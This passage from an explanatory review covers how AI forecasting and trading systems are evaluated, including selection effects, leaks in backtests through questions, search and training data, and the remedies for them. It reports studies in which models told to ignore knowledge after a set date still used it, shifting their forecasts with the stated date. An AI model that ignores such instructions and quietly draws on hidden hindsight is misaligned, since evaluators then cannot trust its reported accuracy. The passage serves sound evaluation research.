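| Trading rule | Trades | Return on stake | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks cheap | 58 | −10.7% | −24.7% to 3.2% |
| More money on larger disagreements | 58 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
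| $10 where the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% | −25.1% to 6.8% |
| $10 after risk and quality filters | 42 | −4.7% | −20.6% to 11.5% |
| Same filters, quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | +15.9% | 3.8% to 30.0% |

The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Staking more when the AI disagreed more with the market led to ruinous losses, because those were often the forecasts where it was most wrong. Yet one of the five rules made a profit from the same archive, so a profitable account doesn't establish that the AI behind it forecasts well.

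The profit is uncertain. It amounts to $131 and includes unsettled positions valued at market prices. The confidence interval assumes that the trades are independent. When the researchers added 90 trades from an earlier version of the system and staked $10 on each, the return was 5.9%, and the confidence interval included zero.

Training a model to predict more accurately can also make its trading less profitable. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. Its predictions became more accurate, but it earned less in simulated trading than the untrained model. According to Wang and colleagues, the most accurate version lost 14.8%. Jang and colleagues blame the training reward, which was the same for every correct answer. A model can score well on that reward by predicting many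 small movements correctly while missing the few large ones that determine profit.

### Contests and reported fortunes

In stock and cryptocurrency trading, the direction of the market adds another source of luck, because a model that nearly always bets on rising prices will look skilled whenever the market goes up. In one round of Alpha Arena, a live contest between language models, each model had $10,000 and two weeks to trade American technology stocks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and more than four-fifths of the portfolios ended down, according to FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that in one run Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets.

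Trading profits can also disappear quickly. In the contest's first season, DeepSeek's account passed $23,000 on October 27, and according to AI World, a big collapse began two days later.

The founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander recounts the claim in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* and believes it, but he gives no trading records.

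At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million. Luck alone would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the trader had been picked in advance. But Alexander heard about this trader because of the result, and if a million people tried to turn $35 into $2 million, about 17 could succeed by luck. Preseen's other results make some skill plausible. It placed third in the spring Metaculus Cup and won a Metaculus contest on financial markets, though a Preseen bot was only 40th partway through the summer Cup.

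Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence of good judgment on difficult questions. Alexander thinks AIs profit partly because they can search for mispriced contracts and bet on hundreds of markets a week. When he asked whether the founder could repeat the feat, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Another company, FutureSearch, told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's direction. Alexander notes that this could be luck, although the company claimed similar results on Kalshi and Polymarket.

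Stories of trading profit come from a selected group. The Motley Fool's *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* (2026) reports that over 82% of Polymarket wallets lost money in 2025, and CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that more than half of accounts lost money on those elections. Winners are a minority but still numerous, and they have more reason than losers to talk to journalists and investors.

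### How gambling wins contests

Contests make selection worse because they reward correlated risks, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of an AI that treats one presidential candidate's victory as settled. To illustrate the size of the reward with invented numbers, suppose that each of two candidates has a 50% chance of winning, and that each question has a 90% or a 10% chance of YES depending on the winner. An honest entrant answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25, where lower is better. An entrant who bets on one candidate scores about 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise, for an average of 0.41.

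The gambler is a much worse forecaster but will win the contest half the time. If nine equally good honest entrants face one gambler, each of the nine has less than a 6% chance of coming first. If there is a gambler on each side, one of them always wins. The same applies in a trading contest, where an entrant who stakes everything on one candidate at 50 cents has a 50% chance of doubling the account.

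Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who arranged his answers "to maximize my probability of winning". They say it is unclear whether AI forecasters do the same. But an overconfident model can top a leaderboard without any strategy, because among many overconfident models, one is likely to be overconfident in the direction that turns out to be right.

### Separating skill from selection

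Publishing forecasts in advance would let outsiders score the AI's probabilities separately from its bet sizes. A trader who doesn't want to reveal a profitable idea can first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the markets settle, the trader releases the file and anyone can check that it matches the code. The trader must release every file, because otherwise they could easily prepare contradictory forecasts and show only the successful ones.

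Claims about trading profit need complete records, including fees, deposits, withdrawals and any accounts that failed. Polymarket provides some of these records because its trades are on a public blockchain. Wang and colleagues link to their system's live account, which had made $53.92 from 20 predictions. But a public account doesn't show what other accounts its owner has. Auditors should also use the blockchain records rather than Polymarket's public data feed, because Dubach found that the trade directions inferred from the feed matched the blockchain only about 59% of the time.

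Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods to expose gamblers. Both the forecast dates and the settlement dates must differ between periods, so that an event like the 2024 election affects only one of them. A gambler who wins half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of winning four such tests in a row. However, a skilled AI may also fail to profit repeatedly once competitors have corrected the prices it used to exploit, though its published forecasts could still show that its probabilities remained accurate.

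## Leaks in backtests through question choice and search

Live tests and trading accounts can take months, and nobody can rerun them once the questions have resolved. A backtest takes hours, and a developer can use it to compare old and new versions of a forecasting system on the same questions. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 1,417 questions and research notes that Gemini 3.0 Pro had received. The newer model scored 0.129 and the older one 0.138 (lower is better), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.016 for the improvement.

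Liptay and Schwarz work at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that Schwarz runs. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody backtests human traders, because people cannot forget what has already happened. A language model's training data stops at some date, so the model can in principle forecast later events without knowing how they turned out.

Leaks matter most in comparisons with a market. A price recorded on the forecast date contains no later information, so whatever leaks into a backtest helps only the AI. Even a small leak can make an AI that forecasts worse than the market appear to beat it. Some leaks come from the model's training data, which is a separate problem, but the choice of questions and the search tool can reveal answers even when the training data doesn't contain them.

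### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues use the example of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a reasonable question in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in a 2025 backtest, that answer must be NO. An AI can work this out without any information about her health.

For most questions with distant deadlines, the clue instead points to YES. Suppose that in 2023 someone writes 100 questions about whether different events will happen within ten years, and each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the decade. By 2025 about six of the events have happened, and the other 94 questions are still open. A backtest that keeps only resolved questions therefore includes only those six, all with the answer YES. A forecaster who correctly says 30% scores 0.49 on them, while one who says YES to everything scores a perfect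 0.

An AI can benefit from this without working it out. If a developer tries many prompts on such a dataset and keeps the one that scores best, that prompt will probably make the model lean towards YES.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. If an AI would otherwise score 0.25 on such questions and the leak lowers that to 0, its average improves by about 0.01 on the first dataset and 0.025 on the second. These gains are comparable to the 0.015 by which the AIA Forecaster trailed liquid markets.

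The remedy is to use a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This depends on the question's deadline, not on when it resolved. A question with a June deadline that resolved in March is safe to use in July, and the question about the Queen could not be used until 2026. The rule excludes almost all long-range questions, since a model whose training data ends six months ago can be tested only on questions with deadlines in those six months.

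### Questions written from the news

Researchers who need more questions often have a language model write them from news articles, phrased as if the event were still to come. These articles mostly cover things that happened. Few report that schools in Washington stayed open this week, for example, so few of the questions are about events that didn't happen.

The questions can also be too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues quote one from a dataset by Dai and colleagues about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put the chance near zero, but one who knows where the questions come from would answer YES. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are of this type.

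To measure how well answers could be predicted from the questions' wording alone, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones without showing it any articles. It reached about 80% accuracy on the Dai dataset. According to the paper's main text, these were yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, but in the appendix describing the experiment they have four options, where guessing gets 25%. Either way, a model with no knowledge of the events could answer most of the questions. When the researchers regenerated the dataset with a newer model and better prompts, accuracy on four-option questions fell to 55%, still more than double the rate from guessing. On yes-or-no questions written by people, accuracy was 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold.

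Some researchers add copies of the questions, altered so that the answer is reversed. This removes the bias towards YES, but the questions are still strangely specific. It also doesn't add the questions that nobody wrote. A company that closes in early 2025 gets little coverage afterwards, so someone writing questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 might well have faced that question.

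*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) avoids yes-or-no questions. The benchmark replays the first three months of 2026 day by day, and AI agents must name outcomes themselves, such as the next prime minister of Nepal. Filtering left only 330 questions from more than 10,000 Al Jazeera articles. The team discarded some questions because their answers had become clear too early. A question about which country a health body would review for measles in April 2026 seemed sound until GPT-5.5, with web access, found that the answer was already clear in November 2025.

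Some of the news bias probably remains. Goel and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro lost points by predicting outcomes such as "no new appointment". Such predictions would sometimes be right in a live test, but they will seldom be right when the questions come from reports of things that happened. Goel and colleagues also removed questions that models could confidently answer from information available by June 2025. This distorts the difficulty, so the best agent's 25% accuracy is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary questions.

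The cleanest solution is to write the questions before anyone knows the answers and save them for later. FutureSearch did this for the benchmark that Liptay and colleagues describe, writing 1,499 questions in October 2025 that resolved by December. The researchers later removed 82 for reasons such as ambiguous wording. Removing so few left little room to select questions by their outcomes.

### What date-limited search lets through

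Most AI forecasters search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. The simplest method is a search engine's date filter, which fails in several ways.

Website owners update pages without changing the stated date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether, as of November 2021, North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date-filtered results included a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches through 2023, and an unchanged 2016 article with a sidebar linking to news of a December 2023 launch. Omissions can also reveal outcomes. A timeline of relations between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war reveals that there was no war by 2024.

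Search rankings can also leak information about the future, and this is harder to detect because every page can be correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got articles about American politics near the top, including one explaining the Electoral College. The date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. Search engines rank old pages by what is relevant now, so the results give an AI a hint about which subjects will matter. Nobody seems to have measured how much this alone improves forecasts.

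El Lahib and colleagues measured leaks in the pages that date-limited searches return. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, limiting results to dates before the day the question opened, and did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, graded each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cutoff) to 4 (states the answer). Two people graded 134 of the pages, and the model gave the same grade on 76% of them when the two lowest grades were counted as one.

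| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page stating the answer | 41% | 55% |

Leaks were more common with older cutoffs, presumably because site owners had more time to update their pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

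The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, using different sets of the Google pages.

| Pages shown to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages stating the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

More than 70 pages without leaks barely improved the model's forecasts, while about five pages with leaks more than halved its Brier score. So if a backtest shows a large benefit from date-limited search, leakage is an obvious possible explanation.

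The experiment exaggerates the effect on a typical backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that stated the answer, and the model saw the leaked pages without dozens of clean ones around them. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have marked as leaks exactly the pages it found convincing. As a rough guess, if an AI got the full improvement of 0.134 on the 41% of questions where Google returned the answer, and none on the rest, its average score would still improve by 0.055, more than three times the AIA Forecaster's deficit against liquid markets.

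### Filtering the search results

Many developers add a second language model that reads each search result and removes anything from after the cutoff. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports an audit of one such filter on 2,272 results that had already passed the date filter of the search engine Brave. Another language model judged that 341 of these results (15%) still leaked information from after the cutoff. The added filter had caught 320 of the leaks but had also removed 577 clean results, including a general page about June weather in Dijon.

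Only 1.5% of the results that reached the forecaster were leaks, but a forecaster reads many results per question. At least one leak got through on 14 (18%) of the 76 questions that used web search. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of the AIA Forecaster's search results leaked. That figure is also a share of results, so the share of questions affected may be much higher.

A filter that catches every leak can still distort the evidence. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that is given the true answer and removes any page that states or strongly implies it. With the filter on, the scores of five models on 61 questions fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Much of that drop must come from removing leaks, since most of the models had scored between 60 and 70 with the open web. But such a filter may also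 remove a legitimate early poll that shows the eventual winner far ahead and keep one that shows a rival ahead. The forecaster would then get evidence tilted against the truth, and its score would be too low.

Paleka and colleagues describe the opposite error. An article that was later updated may have originally argued for the outcome that didn't happen. A live forecaster would have read the original version and perhaps believed it. The filter removes the updated article altogether, so the AI in the backtest isn't misled by it and its score is too high.

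Only a comparison with live forecasts can show which errors dominate. *FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-week backtest with a live test of the same length, using three models on three kinds of forecasting task about American companies and share prices. Higher scores were better. With unrestricted search, the backtest and live scores differed by 0.120 on average. Checking page dates reduced the gap to 0.062, and adding a language-model filter reduced it to 0.029. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted how shares would react to news, its advantage in the backtest fell from 0.231 to 0.188 with date checks and to 0.008 with the filter.

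This is good evidence that filters bring backtests closer to reality and that date checks alone are not enough. But it covers only one market and two short periods, and the questions in one week may have been easier than those in the other. A remaining gap of 0.029 matters a great deal when someone claims a small edge over a market price, though it matters little to a developer comparing two versions of a system, provided that both benefit equally.

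### Storing the web in advance

When FutureSearch writes a question, its research agents collect everything they can find on the subject, typically 10,000 to 20,000 pages, and the company stores the text. In later backtests, the AI can search and read only those stored pages, not the open web. No one can update them, so no page can contain news from after the day it was captured.

The benchmark has 1,417 questions, with about 10,100 stored pages per question. Among AI agents that did their own research in this archive, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score at 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143, GPT-5.4 at 0.151 and Grok 4.20 at 0.165. FutureSearch's own system, which uses techniques such as averaging several runs and correcting for known biases, scored 0.119 on a slightly smaller set of questions. Liptay and colleagues say the benchmark can detect differences as small as 0.004.

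Using archived pages doesn't remove the ranking problem, because today's search engine still determines which old pages the AI sees first. *OracleProto* (2026) notes that FutureSearch's original benchmark sends each query to a live search engine and then returns only pages that are in the archive. The new benchmark uses the same search system.

An archive can also make an AI look worse than it is, because the AI cannot find pages that nobody saved. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight separate forecasts on each of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty, and on 89 questions all eight were on the wrong side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues say that missing pages could explain some of these failures, but so could poor judgment or unlikely outcomes.

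FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, also addresses leaks through search rankings. It uses 7.36 million news articles from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and adds each day's articles only when the simulation reaches that day. Its search tool relies partly on an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings can be matched. The embedding model finished training in mid-2025, so events in 2026 cannot have influenced how it matches passages.

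They built this archive after a trial with Brave failed. In the trial, an agent with a simulated date of January 30 searched for favourites in the women's downhill at the 2026 Winter Olympics, with results limited to pages dated no later than that day. Brave returned a fan page dated January 9 that listed all three medallists of a race held in February.

An AI restricted to news has less information than traders do. On the market for Nepal's next prime minister, GPT-5.5's forecast moved in the same direction as Polymarket's but slightly later, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the lack of social media posts in the archive. The model was ahead of the market on the Super Bowl and a Portuguese election, and well behind on the Grammys and a British by-election. A handful of markets chosen for illustration can't show whether the model or the market is better overall.

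### Hindcast's sealed archive

*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses social media, which FutureSim lacks. Its archive contains 18.3 million posts and comments from 20 Reddit communities, dated January 2024 to January 2026. The archive comes from monthly copies of the site, so later edits and deletions don't affect it.

Every request to the archive includes a cutoff time, and the database returns only documents created before it. This limit applies whether the AI searches, opens a comment thread or looks up an author's earlier posts, and the AI cannot turn it off. The cutoff is the day before the market closes, or January 31, 2026 for markets that close after the archive ends. The median gap between cutoff and close is 23 days.

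Even this may leave a small leak. Ye and colleagues drop posts with a voting score below 5. Votes build up after a post appears, so some of the votes that decided whether a post stayed in the archive may have been cast after the cutoff. If readers vote for predictions that turn out right, the archive will contain slightly too many correct predictions.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without access to the archive. Search improved the Brier score for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B had the largest proportional improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179, and Gemma-3-27B went from 0.214 to 0.184. A small DeepSeek model got worse, going from 0.256 to 0.318, perhaps because its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence. Even with search, three of the nine models scored worse than 0.25, the score from always answering 50%.

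Search helped most on sports, awards and commodity prices, where Reddit users discuss checkable facts. It did the most harm on entertainment, largely on questions about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted that. With search, they found posts from excited fans and raised their forecasts.

### How Hindcast chose its questions

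These results depend on which 216 questions Ye and colleagues kept from 3,427 markets that had resolved YES or NO. For each market, Qwen3-32B searched the archive and graded how strongly the posts supported the side that won. It added two points for explicit evidence, added one for vague evidence, and subtracted one for contrary evidence. The researchers kept only the markets it rated as having strong evidence. They wanted to exclude events that Reddit had ignored, which is sensible, but their test also tends to exclude events that Reddit got wrong.

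An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose Reddit users discuss 100 evenly balanced questions at length and favour the right side on 60 of them. Without search, an AI answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. With search, it gives 80% to whichever side the users favour.

| Questions in the test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Only the 60 that Reddit got right | 0.25 | 0.04 |

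Search makes the forecasts worse overall, but it appears to improve them greatly on the selected questions. The real selection was less extreme, since search still misled the models about pop songs. But the experiment does not show that searching Reddit would improve forecasts on markets chosen without knowledge of the outcome. Another concern is that Qwen3-32B, which judged the evidence, gained the most in proportion from reading it. That may be because it is one of the two largest models in the test, or because the same posts influenced both its judgments and its forecasts.

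So the choice of questions lets later knowledge into the test, even though the time check keeps later posts out. This is a subtler form of the problem with the question about the Queen, because whether a question enters the test depends on its answer.

Ye and colleagues also planned to compare each forecast with Polymarket's price at the cutoff, but they publish no figures for the price. They planned to measure the distance between forecast and price, which rewards copying the price. On these questions, even scoring both against the outcome would be unfair to the market, because 83% of markets in the full pool resolved NO, but the researchers selected 106 that resolved YES and 110 that resolved NO. Suppose every market in the pool had been priced at 17%, which would have been right on average. In the full pool, those prices would score 0.14, far better than the 0.25 from always answering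 50%. In a sample with equal numbers of YES and NO, the same prices would score 0.36, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would appear to be much better than the market.

Researchers could correct that second distortion by giving NO questions more weight, to match their share of the full pool, but weighting can't correct the selection by evidence if the cases where Reddit was wrong are missing. A fairer version of Hindcast, with the same archive and time check, would count the relevant posts made before the cutoff, whichever side they favoured, and keep every market with more than a fixed number of them.

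## Leaks in backtests through the model's training

A backtest with fairly chosen questions and a sealed archive can still leak, because the model may have learned the outcomes during training. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If that text reports who won an election, the model can learn the result and recall it without searching.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much GPT-4o remembers. They asked it for economic figures, giving only the series name and date, and showed it undated front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data is said to end.

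| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing level (average error) | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Unemployment rate (average error, percentage points) | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Month and year of a day's headlines (share correct) | 90% | 21% |

A small error doesn't by itself show that a model remembers the answer. When the researchers added the previous two days' closing levels to the question, GPT-4o's error on the S&P 500 for dates after its training cutoff fell to 0.64%, because the index rarely moves far in a day. Its performance before and after the cutoff then differed only in predicting the direction of the next move, which it got right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

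A model can also benefit from hindsight without remembering the exact answer. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call it optimistic, while one trained on text about the 2008 crash might call it negative. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change on learning what happened next. It would not change if the task were extracting a company's name from a document, but it would if the task were picking out the most important risks.

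A model that remembers even a few outcomes can make a comparison with a market unreliable. On the liquid markets described earlier, a forecaster with the AIA Forecaster's average error would have matched the market price's accuracy if it had already known the answers to 12% of the questions.

### Why a stated cutoff is no guarantee

Developers publish training cutoffs to tell users the date after which answers become unreliable, not to help researchers separate training data from test questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date may cover only the first and largest stage of training. Developers later adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and the rated conversations can mention newer events. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

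The system prompt, the standing instructions the developer places before every conversation, can also contain news. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Paleka and colleagues also asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, one month after the official one, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. The date had been announced only on November 8. But in October newspapers were already discussing a November meeting, so the answer may have been a guess, and Paleka and colleagues say they cannot confirm a leak.

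Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that the later stages of training extend a model's knowledge. They tested the same version of GPT-4o, and its recall of prices fell sharply after October 2023. Any leak past the official cutoff date was probably small, then. But a model could learn about a famous meeting from a few stray conversations more easily than it could learn a table of prices.

The safe limit is the model's release date, since a model can't train on text that doesn't exist yet. This works as long as the developer leaves the released version unchanged and adds no news to its system prompt. In a comparison with market prices, the forecast date should also fall after the release. Otherwise, a model released in June could beat a price from March by using what it learned about April and May.

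Many published tests do not meet this standard. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from July to December 2024 and relied on the models' stated training cutoffs. Only one of the twelve, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out before the first question. The best scorer, OpenAI's o3, has a stated cutoff of May 2024, but the version Lu used dates from April 2025. Lu still found that the models did significantly worse than expert forecasters, and a leak could only have made that gap look smaller.

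The release-date rule leaves few questions to test on. At roughly a hundred suitable questions a month, a researcher would have 300 questions by three months after a model's release, enough to reliably detect only price errors of about 16 percentage points or more. Paleka and colleagues suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff as a compromise, but developers now release models so soon after their cutoffs that this may add few questions.

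### Telling a model to forget

An easier method is to use old questions and instruct the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* on nine models with 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups.

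Without the instruction, they did much better on the older questions, scoring about 0.11, than on the newer ones, where they scored about 0.25, which is no better than always answering 50%. The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The paper gives the remaining gap as 0.13 in one place and 0.064 to 0.086 in another. The smaller figures fit better, because half of the original gap is about 0.07. Even a gap of 0.07 is more than four times the AIA Forecaster's deficit against liquid markets.

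Two checks make it unlikely that the newer questions were simply harder. Metaculus users, judged on their forecasts from each question's first two weeks, scored 0.232 on the older group and 0.243 on the newer one. The second check compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Each model's score worsened sharply around its own stated cutoff, which suggests that the official dates are roughly right, though not guaranteed.

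Reading a model's explanation does not reveal the leak. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, an automated check found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the explanations, yet the gap remained. The gap was larger for the three models trained specifically to reason (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Elections and wars get so much news coverage that a model has many chances to learn how they turned out.

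Not every backtest shows such an advantage. In their Polymarket test, Li, Li and Cong found that all four Claude models scored worse on questions from before 2025 than on those from after mid-2025. Two Qwen models with a 2023 cutoff showed the same pattern, so the older questions may have been harder. Many Polymarket questions are also too minor for the training text to cover well. Three of the four Claude cutoffs fall after the start of the supposedly unseen period, which makes the comparison less clear.

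### Changing the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) describe a way to check whether a model obeys such an instruction that doesn't require new events. They gave a model the current US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the date as, for example, May 15, 2005, and the other used the same figures with the date February 15, 2030. Both included an instruction to ignore everything the model knew from after May 2002. A model that obeyed should give the same range of forecasts for both dates.

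The researchers ran this test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, collecting 100 forecasts for each version. All three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, the models usually described the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date, but focused more on inflation when it gave 2030. Kimi-K2 mentioned stress in the financial system, although it was instructed to ignore everything after November 2005.

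This shows that the models didn't follow their instructions, but it doesn't show that they used knowledge of the outcomes. A forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about the crisis. In a second test, the researchers therefore let the models use everything known up to the forecast date. The forecasts still differed between the real and fake dates, but knowledge the models were allowed to use could explain the difference. The researchers rarely found clear hindsight in the explanations they read, but in one forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices at the end of that year.

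Models might also react to the year 2030 itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for different future dates. Most of the differences were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Qwen3 was an exception, as its growth forecasts changed with the month.

Their second test also points to a problem that would remain even if a model could forget outcomes. A model asked about 2008 has read years of analysis of the months before the forecast date, but a model asked about next year has no such background on recent months unless it searches for it. A model's accuracy on old dates could therefore overstate its accuracy in live use.

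Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that instructing a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date can never fully prevent leaks. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters past its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though that figure rests on just six quarters. Lower accuracy after 2010 would not have shown that the instruction worked, because the model could have been imitating a poor forecaster while still using what it remembered. The same objection applies to retraining a model to forget what it learned.

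Researchers can still estimate the size of a leak across many questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* does so by comparing different periods and models. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks the model to recall whether each outcome went up or down, then checks whether its forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. Neither method recovers the forecast the model would have made without remembering the outcome. Economists who need forecasts free of such leaks can have models estimate statistics before their official release, as in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026).

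### Stock-market backtests

In finance, a leak can persuade someone to invest in a strategy that works only on past data. Researchers often try to prevent this by removing company names and dates from the documents they give a model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the opening remarks of an earnings call with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It still identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. It also identified each of the seven largest technology companies in more than 85% of their anonymised calls, and Apple, Meta and Microsoft in all of theirs.

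Earlier studies disagree about how much this matters. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found that Llama models listed COVID-19 among companies' risks when given documents from before the pandemic. But Glasserman and Lin (2023) found that trading on headlines worked better with company names removed, even in periods covered by the training data. They attribute this to the model's general impressions of a company, which distracted it from the news and hurt trading results more than memory helped them.

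*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o. It compared their results on Nasdaq-100 shares in the second and third quarters of 2021, well within the period covered by the training data, with their results in the second half of 2024. The market rose about 13% to 14% in each period. The systems' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

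The paper says that returns "evaporate" after the cutoff, but its figures show that up to half of the profit remained. Two half-years are also a small sample, and conditions can differ between periods even when the overall market rises equally in both. In another experiment, the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators shown to the systems and found that 69% to 82% of the decisions stayed the same. Memory could explain this, but so could a tendency to recommend buying regardless of the input.

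Testing on a few famous shares is another way to use hindsight. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing framework called FINSABER to correct for this. FinMem, one of the systems they examined, was originally reported to gain 62% on Tesla shares over six months. When they reran it with GPT-4o, it gained 5%. They then tested it and another system, FinAgent, over two decades on randomly chosen shares, including those of companies that had since left the stock market. Holding the shares returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem.

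Most of those two decades fell within the models' training data, so memory should have helped the trading systems. They still lost to a strategy that requires no forecasts, so a leak evidently does not guarantee a profit. GPT-4o's memory of share prices also varies by company. In Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests, its average error was 0.4% for Meta's share price but 36% for Apple's, which has a much longer history.

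### Models trained only on old text

The most direct fix is to train a model only on text from before the forecast date. Researchers can do this efficiently by training on text in date order and saving a copy of the model after each year of text. The 2015 copy can then forecast 2016 without having been trained on text from that year. Economists call these chronologically consistent models.

Such models are less capable than leading ones. Eliseev and Seleznev write that all the ones they know of are several orders of magnitude smaller, because training a large model for every year would be too expensive. A backtest on a small model shows only how well that model forecasts, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a much stronger one. The training text must also be correctly dated, because web pages updated without a change of date would leak later information into training,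 just as they do into search results.

### Training a forecaster on past events

The leak also occurs when developers use past events to train a model to forecast. Suppose they take questions from 2024 and ask the model to answer each as if it were January 1 of that year, then adjust the model according to the outcome. If the questions come in random order, the model may learn who won the presidential election before it has to forecast the primaries.

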